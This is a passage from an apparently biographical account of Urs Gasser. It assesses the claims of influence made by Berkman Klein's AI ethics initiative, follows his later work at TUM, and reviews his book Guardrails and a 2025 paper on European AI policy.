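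Gasser was a member of Germany's federal Digital Council, a group of outside experts who advised Merkel's government. The center told its donors that it had influenced the national AI strategy through its advisory role there. Gasser's membership shows that he had access to the government, but not what he recommended or whether the strategy would have been different without him. The Oxford Internet Institute, another grantee, made a more modest claim about Germany that is easier to check. It said the government's Data Ethics Commission had cited its research.

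According to the center's annual report, the center gave guidance to a group that then proposed the OECD principles, which 42 countries adopted. Etulain and colleagues made a stronger claim in their 2022 evaluation of the initiative for The Miami Foundation, writing that, by the center's account, its guidance "resulted in" the principles. They cite a report that the center sent its donors in January 2019, four months before the countries adopted the principles, so it could have described the guidance but not its result. The annual report's wording is safer, but it doesn't identify which members of the team took part.

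The ITU claim has the best outside support because the ITU published the module by Gasser and his co-authors on its website. The UN claims are vaguer. The center reported that its memos and discussions had steered a UN coordinating board toward better policies on AI capacity-building, and that it had contributed to a roadmap for how UN agencies could use AI to advance the Sustainable Development Goals. Etulain and colleagues note that the center gave no detail about the context of its advice to the High-Level Committee or the ITU. They also repeat the center's report that work by its Youth and Media team informed UNICEF's guidance on AI for children.

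The center also said it had "enabled" three new institutions in Asia: the Center for AI and Data Governance at Singapore Management University, an organization in Bangkok and a Center for Global AI Governance at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan. A year earlier it had said it played "a key role" in the Singapore center. The evaluation repeats the Singapore claim, describes the Thai institution as a branch of the Digital Asia Hub and does not mention Taiwan. Helping to start a center could range from designing its research program to introducing two people at a conference, and Berkman Klein's reports seldom specify what it did. Without statements from the new institutions, it is safe to say only that Berkman Klein was in contact with their founders and encouraged them.

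### The 2022 evaluation

Etulain and colleagues reviewed more than 200 documents from The Miami Foundation, including proposals, grant agreements and reports by grantees. Between October 2021 and February 2022 they interviewed 30 of the 37 people they approached: 25 from grantees, three from the anchor institutions and two from outside organizations. They also sent a survey to 37 grantees, and eight replied.

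This method was good for finding out what grantees had done and what they thought they had achieved, but much weaker for testing whether they were right. With only two outside interviews, the evaluators had little chance to ask ministries or UN agencies what they had done with the advice. The evaluators also had to reconstruct the initiative's theory of change, its account of how its activities would lead to results, because nobody had written one down at the start. They acknowledge that they did not measure most of the examples of influence, but took them from grantees or inferred them.

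The evaluation's references for its claims about Germany's strategy, the OECD principles, the UN roadmap and the centers in Singapore and Thailand all lead back to Berkman Klein's reports to its donors. The evaluation therefore can't count as independent confirmation of those claims, even though it comes from outside Harvard. It does show that the center made the same claims to its donors as it did in public.

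Across the whole initiative, 14 of the 39 grantees gave examples of informing policymakers or companies, and ten linked their work to specific changes. In the public sector, those changes were mostly local and in the United States, such as bans on face surveillance in Massachusetts towns. Six grantees gave examples of informing international institutions, but only two linked their work to a policy change there. One of the two was Berkman Klein, which linked its work to the OECD principles. The evaluators call both links tentative.

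Etulain and colleagues criticized the initiative's international reach. Only 15 percent of grantees were outside the United States, and academic institutions received 80 percent of the money. They concluded that the initiative "could have done more," given its international ambitions. Their count of six foreign grantees, two each in South America, Britain and Asia, seems to leave out the University of Regina in Canada. Including it raises the share only to 18 percent.

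The four grantees in South America and Asia received about $555,000, or 2.4 percent of all grants. More than two-thirds of that went to ITS Rio and the Digital Asia Hub, both close partners of Berkman Klein. The anchor institutions also spent some of their own grants on events abroad, so 2.4 percent understates what the initiative spent on these regions. Even so, the initiative's grants fit the pattern described in the framing document from Rio, which had warned that institutions in the Global North dominate research and had called for redistributing funding.

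In its first grant agreement, from September 2017, Berkman Klein promised that its work with the Media Lab would create a "common roof" for people working on AI ethics and governance. The evaluators found no official effort to bring the projects together, though grantees sometimes attended each other's meetings. ITS Rio and the Digital Asia Hub did teach a summer school on disinformation together. They already knew each other through the Network of Centers, which suggests that regular contact across the initiative might have led to more joint work.

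Etulain and colleagues also give reasons to judge the initiative less harshly. AI ethics was a young field in 2016 and 2017, and early work in a field tends to produce papers and meetings before it changes policy. Some influence probably went unreported, since officials and companies don't always reveal whose advice they took. Several interviewees regarded the anchor institutions as leaders that had helped the field grow. Some of the groundwork also lasted, including the Digital Asia Hub, which was still active in 2022. Malavika Jayaram, who ran the hub, recalled that when it started "we didn't really see anyone looking at trends" across the region.

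These points are fair, and the first especially applies to a track that began with a listening tour. But they excuse the shortage of proven results better than they excuse the choice of grantees, which the donors and anchor institutions could have changed at any time.

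## The move to Munich and later work, 2021 to 2026

Gasser had just left Harvard for the Technical University of Munich (TUM) when the evaluators began their interviews about the initiative in October 2021. At TUM he became professor of public policy, governance and innovative technology. He also became rector of the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy, which teaches political science at TUM, and founding dean of a new School of Social Sciences and Technology.

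He still held all three in the summer of 2026. The Munich School of Politics and Public Policy says its advisory board reappointed him as rector in June 2024, and the school's *HfP Graduation Ceremony 2026* (2026) names him as rector. The TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology's *Results of the 2025 university elections* reports his re-election as dean. He also kept his seat on Berkman Klein's board of directors, according to the center. *Prof. Dr. Urs Gasser*, his profile in TUM's directory of professors, lists him as a visiting professor of law at Harvard.

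As rector, Gasser has more formal authority than he had as executive director at Harvard, where the board made the final decisions on money and personnel. The rector sets the Munich School's strategic and academic direction, makes financial decisions and hires staff.

### Social science at a technical university

Gasser arrived while TUM was reorganizing under a plan called TUM Agenda 2030, which aimed to combine engineering with the humanities and social sciences in research and teaching. The university called this "human-centered engineering" and set up a new system of schools to support it. Gasser's school has three departments, which cover governance, education, and the relations between science, technology and society. It began the 2023/24 academic year with nine new professors, according to TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology's *Distinguished Nine* (2023).

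In a 2022 interview with TUM, *What does society need from us?*, Gasser said he had moved partly because he liked the university's view of how the role of universities in society was changing. He argued that new technologies will succeed and do good only if the people developing them also consider their social, political, economic and ethical context. He expected engineering students to welcome this, since many of the young people in the climate and social justice movements were studying at TUM.

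This was a new approach to a problem the initiative's 2017 proposal had described, the disconnect between AI's designers and experts on its consequences. Berkman Klein mostly tried to bring the two groups together after they had trained separately, but a university that teaches engineers can start earlier. A student learning to build hiring software, for example, could study discrimination law in the same degree. Gasser gave the interview a few months after he arrived, so it is evidence of TUM's plans, not of whether its engineers now design things differently.

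### The Think Tank and the Generative AI Task Force

Gasser also told the university that good teaching and excellent research were not enough. In the pandemic, politicians had to decide faster than scientists could produce knowledge, and they needed simple messages from scientists, who "love complexity." The TUM Think Tank, started in 2022, is meant to help with this. It brings researchers together with officials, companies and civil society groups to work on urgent problems. Agora Verkehrswende's *TUM Think Tank* gives the think tank's two guiding questions: how to design technologies in a democratic, responsible and human-centered way, and how to use them for the good of society.

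TUM credits Gasser with spearheading the Think Tank. Markus Siewert has been its managing director since April 2022, according to his page on bst-europe.eu, so he has presumably handled most of the daily work.

The Think Tank's best-known project on AI is its Generative AI Task Force, which Becker (2023) announced for the university on April 19, 2023. Generative AI produces text, images, computer code and other material. Gasser chaired the task force with Enkelejda Kasneci, a professor of learning technologies, and its 18 founding members worked in fields from radiation oncology to political philosophy. TUM described three planned activities:

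- developing guidelines and regulatory approaches quickly
- giving organizations a forum to discuss practical problems with experts
- alerting people early to coming developments in AI, partly through events with citizens

Experts had recently called for a pause of at least six months in developing the most powerful AI systems. Gasser did not take up that proposal in the announcement. He said the task force wanted to use the technology's potential for innovation while dealing responsibly with its risks.

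Some of the results were small. Garcia (2024), in *Generative AI Taskforce*, introduces a five-minute interview in which the computer scientist Stephan Krusche discusses a plan to add Iris, an AI tool that answers students' questions, to the learning platform Artemis. In a more substantial project, the Think Tank and the task force worked with Bavaria's digital agency to bring AI tools to the state's supreme audit office (Munich School of Politics and Public Policy, *Bavaria's administrations on the path to digital transformation*). Berkman Klein's advice to governments seldom included this kind of practical help. But neither project produced guidelines or regulatory approaches, which Gasser had put first.

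The Think Tank has also published proposals for regulation, including a May 2025 anthology on European digital policy by Kai Zenner and others. The summary Muñoz (2025) published in *The European Way* argues that the EU should replace reactive, piecemeal regulation with a unified approach based on principles, so that it stops being a "digital colony." The Think Tank chose to publish the anthology, but that is not evidence of Gasser's own views.

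### Teaching and quantum technology

The Global Tech Policy Practice, another of the programs TUM credits Gasser with launching, teaches students how governments make digital policy. A guest teacher's account, *Teaching in the Global Tech Policy Practice at TUM* (2024), describes a course with more than a dozen speakers from different countries and disciplines. The course combined the basics of governance with specific policy cases and practical methods, such as quick, simple studies that involve the people a policy affects. The guest called it an exceptional opportunity for students, a favorable judgment from someone who taught in the course.

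Gasser also extended his work to technologies further from everyday use than AI. He co-leads the Quantum Social Lab, a joint project of his chair and the Think Tank that studies how new quantum technologies may affect society. His chair also belongs to TransforM, a research cluster funded by the German Research Foundation. According to TUM, the chair's team there studies how governance can anticipate and adapt to developments in quantum technology and nuclear fusion. Starting early gives regulators a chance to prepare before companies and users form habits that are hard to change, but regulators may prepare for the wrong applications.

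### Advice from Munich

Gasser continued to advise governments, now mainly outside Europe and the United States. He chairs Thailand's international advisory panel on AI governance and has served on the Colombian president's commission of experts on AI. The page for his chair at TUM still listed the Colombian post as current in July 2026, but the university's main profile of him and Stanford Law School both describe it as a past role, so it has probably ended.

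The work in Thailand left more of a public record. Gasser and Constanze Albrecht wrote an essay on the country's efforts to build capacity for putting AI governance into practice, for the launch of an online observatory by UNESCO, the ITU and others. This capacity matters because a government can adopt principles or pass a law without having the staff to apply them, a problem Gasser had raised in the 2018 module for regulators. He also spoke at Chulalongkorn University's law faculty and discussed global AI governance at the Thailand Development Research Institute, a policy think tank.

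He returned to sandboxes, another of the module's tools, when Brazil's data protection authority invited him to a webinar on its pilot sandbox for AI. TUM also lists him as part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance, in which IBM and Accenture are "knowledge partners." According to his profile, he also advises the OECD, UNICEF and UNESCO and belongs to a US National Academies working group on generative AI. These posts show that governments and international bodies continued to want his advice after he left Harvard. As with Berkman Klein's advice, it is hard to establish what they did with it, because the lists give his positions but not his recommendations.

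### *Guardrails*

In 2022 Gasser published another essay with Almeida, *Futures of Digital Governance*. His main work from the Munich years is *Guardrails* (2024), a book he wrote with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford. It is more about how society should guide human decisions when AI can advise people or decide for them than about how to govern AI. They use "guardrails" to mean the outside influences that steer a person's choices, including laws, social norms and technology.

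Mayer-Schönberger explained the book's place in a longer debate to a professional network, and Boye summarized the talk. In the late 1990s, people argued about who controlled the internet's infrastructure, such as routers and domain names. Later they argued about who controlled the data. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger want to move on to the governance of decisions. They propose three principles for good guardrails:

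- They should empower individuals, which means helping people to decide better instead of letting a machine or the group overrule them.
- They should be socially anchored, growing out of public debate and depending on society for their enforcement.
- They should encourage learning, so that both the person deciding and everyone else can do better next time.

Consumer laws that let a buyer cancel a purchase fit these principles well. The buyer still makes the decision, a legislature has debated the rule, and someone who regrets a purchase can learn from it without losing much money. A chip that stops a car from exceeding the speed limit fits them badly, and Mayer-Schönberger gave it as an example of taking a decision away from people. He prefers guardrails that a person can choose to disregard.

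One of the book's examples is the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Germany, which Berkey (2024) retells in *Guardrails*, a review for family doctors. An air traffic controller and an automatic collision warning system gave conflicting instructions, and the pilots had to choose without knowing which was right. The crew that followed the controller made a fatal mistake. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger nevertheless argue that people should not blindly accept a machine's decisions.

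The example is awkward for them, because a firm rule to obey the machine would have prevented this crash. Their argument is stronger for machines with broader tasks. A collision warning system does one narrow thing that engineers can test thoroughly. Software that approves mortgages learns from people's earlier decisions, some of them biased. Berkey reports the book's figure that lenders using such algorithms were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. The bias can grow as more of the data comes from the software's own decisions, so a loan officer who can question the result is valuable. People's freedom to overrule a machine should therefore depend on what it was built to do and how well it has been tested.

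The mortgage case also shows a problem with guardrails that people can choose to disregard. If a loan officer disregards a rule against discrimination, the applicant suffers. The principle of empowering individuals offers more to the person deciding than to the person affected, who may need a binding rule. Social anchoring could provide one, since a democratic society can pass and enforce a discrimination law. But then the two principles conflict, and someone has to decide which comes first.

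Reviewers mostly liked the book. Its publisher, Princeton University Press, quotes Bryson's praise in *Science* for its clarity about governance. The most critical review, Kirkus Reviews' *Guardrails*, called it "a dense, complex read" for academics and warned that readers hoping for a single model of regulation would be disappointed. Berkey was friendlier but also noted that Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger do not provide the ultimate answer.

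Reviewers had made much the same criticism of *Interop* twelve years earlier. The argument of *Guardrails* answers Kirkus Reviews' complaint about the missing model, because a single model would contradict the idea that guardrails should come from each society and change as people learn. Boye also reports that the two authors do not count consistency and coherence among the key principles for designing guardrails. The book's answer does not help a regulator who has to choose between two guardrails that both satisfy the principles.

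### Regulation and advanced AI in 2025 and 2026

Gasser's most detailed recent statement on regulation is *Europe's AI Imperative* (Kasneci, Gasser and colleagues, 2025), a paper by eight TUM professors published during the Paris AI summit of February 2025. It sets out a plan for Europe to catch up with the United States and China. TUM's *Turning Regulatory Foresight into Tech Leadership* names Gjergji Kasneci, a professor of responsible data science, as the group's leader. The paper is therefore good evidence of positions Gasser was willing to endorse, but weaker evidence of which ideas were his.

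The parts on governance are close to Gasser's earlier writing. In 2017 he had expected rules to differ by sector and regulators to keep learning. Kasneci and colleagues want rules tailored to sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing, and a European AI Coordination Council to advise on making the many AI standards work together. For fast-moving fields such as generative AI, they propose that the EU review its definitions and risk levels every 18 months, using feedback from companies, researchers and regulators.

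The reviews might increase uncertainty for innovators, although Kasneci and colleagues expect them to reduce it. If a company spends three years developing a diagnostic tool, the tool's legal category could change twice before it reaches a hospital. The proposal would work better if products already in development could keep their old category for a time, which the paper does not cover.

The larger change is from Gasser's 2017 focus on fairness, accountability and information asymmetry to a focus on European competitiveness. In the 2025 paper, he and his colleagues still call for audits and labels, but competitiveness is their main concern. They warn that Europe could become a regulatory island, "respected but irrelevant," and recommend "light-touch" sandboxes for trying out high-risk uses of AI. In 2023, Gasser had published an article in *Science* titled "An EU landmark for AI governance."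 In the 2025 paper, he and his colleagues do not ask the EU to abandon the AI Act, but they cite a report in which Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, blamed excessive regulation for driving away talent and investment.

Hardware, which was missing from the technical layer of the 2017 model, is now near the top of the list. Kasneci and colleagues want Europe's share of world chip production to rise from under 10 percent to at least 20 percent, along with far more computing power for AI. They favor tax credits, matching funds and vouchers for small firms over large direct subsidies.

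The paper also departs from the center's earlier work on inclusion. It calls for closer cooperation with countries outside the rich West, the "majority world", through university partnerships and development banks. One of its stated aims is to make European values and frameworks the de facto global benchmark. If a country receives training together with European rules, its people have less room for the self-determination that the framing document from Rio called for.

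Gasser's position on advanced AI has changed less. Kasneci and colleagues discuss the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, but focus on labeling, watermarks and support for European languages. They do not discuss people losing control of AI, or human extinction. They support connecting AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models, which is a small step toward the concerns Gasser had set aside in 2017. His chair has also joined alignAI, a doctoral network training 17 researchers to work on language models, including one in his group.

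Gasser's reported remarks in 2026 were about education. At the Munich School's graduation ceremony, he told students that, with knowledge now so easy to access, society needs people who think critically and can shape technological change democratically. This is close to the argument of *Guardrails*, and it assumes that people will still be making the important decisions. Scholars would not normally set out their views on catastrophic risk in a graduation speech or a paper on competitiveness, so the absence of the topic from both is only weak evidence that Gasser thinks the risk is small.
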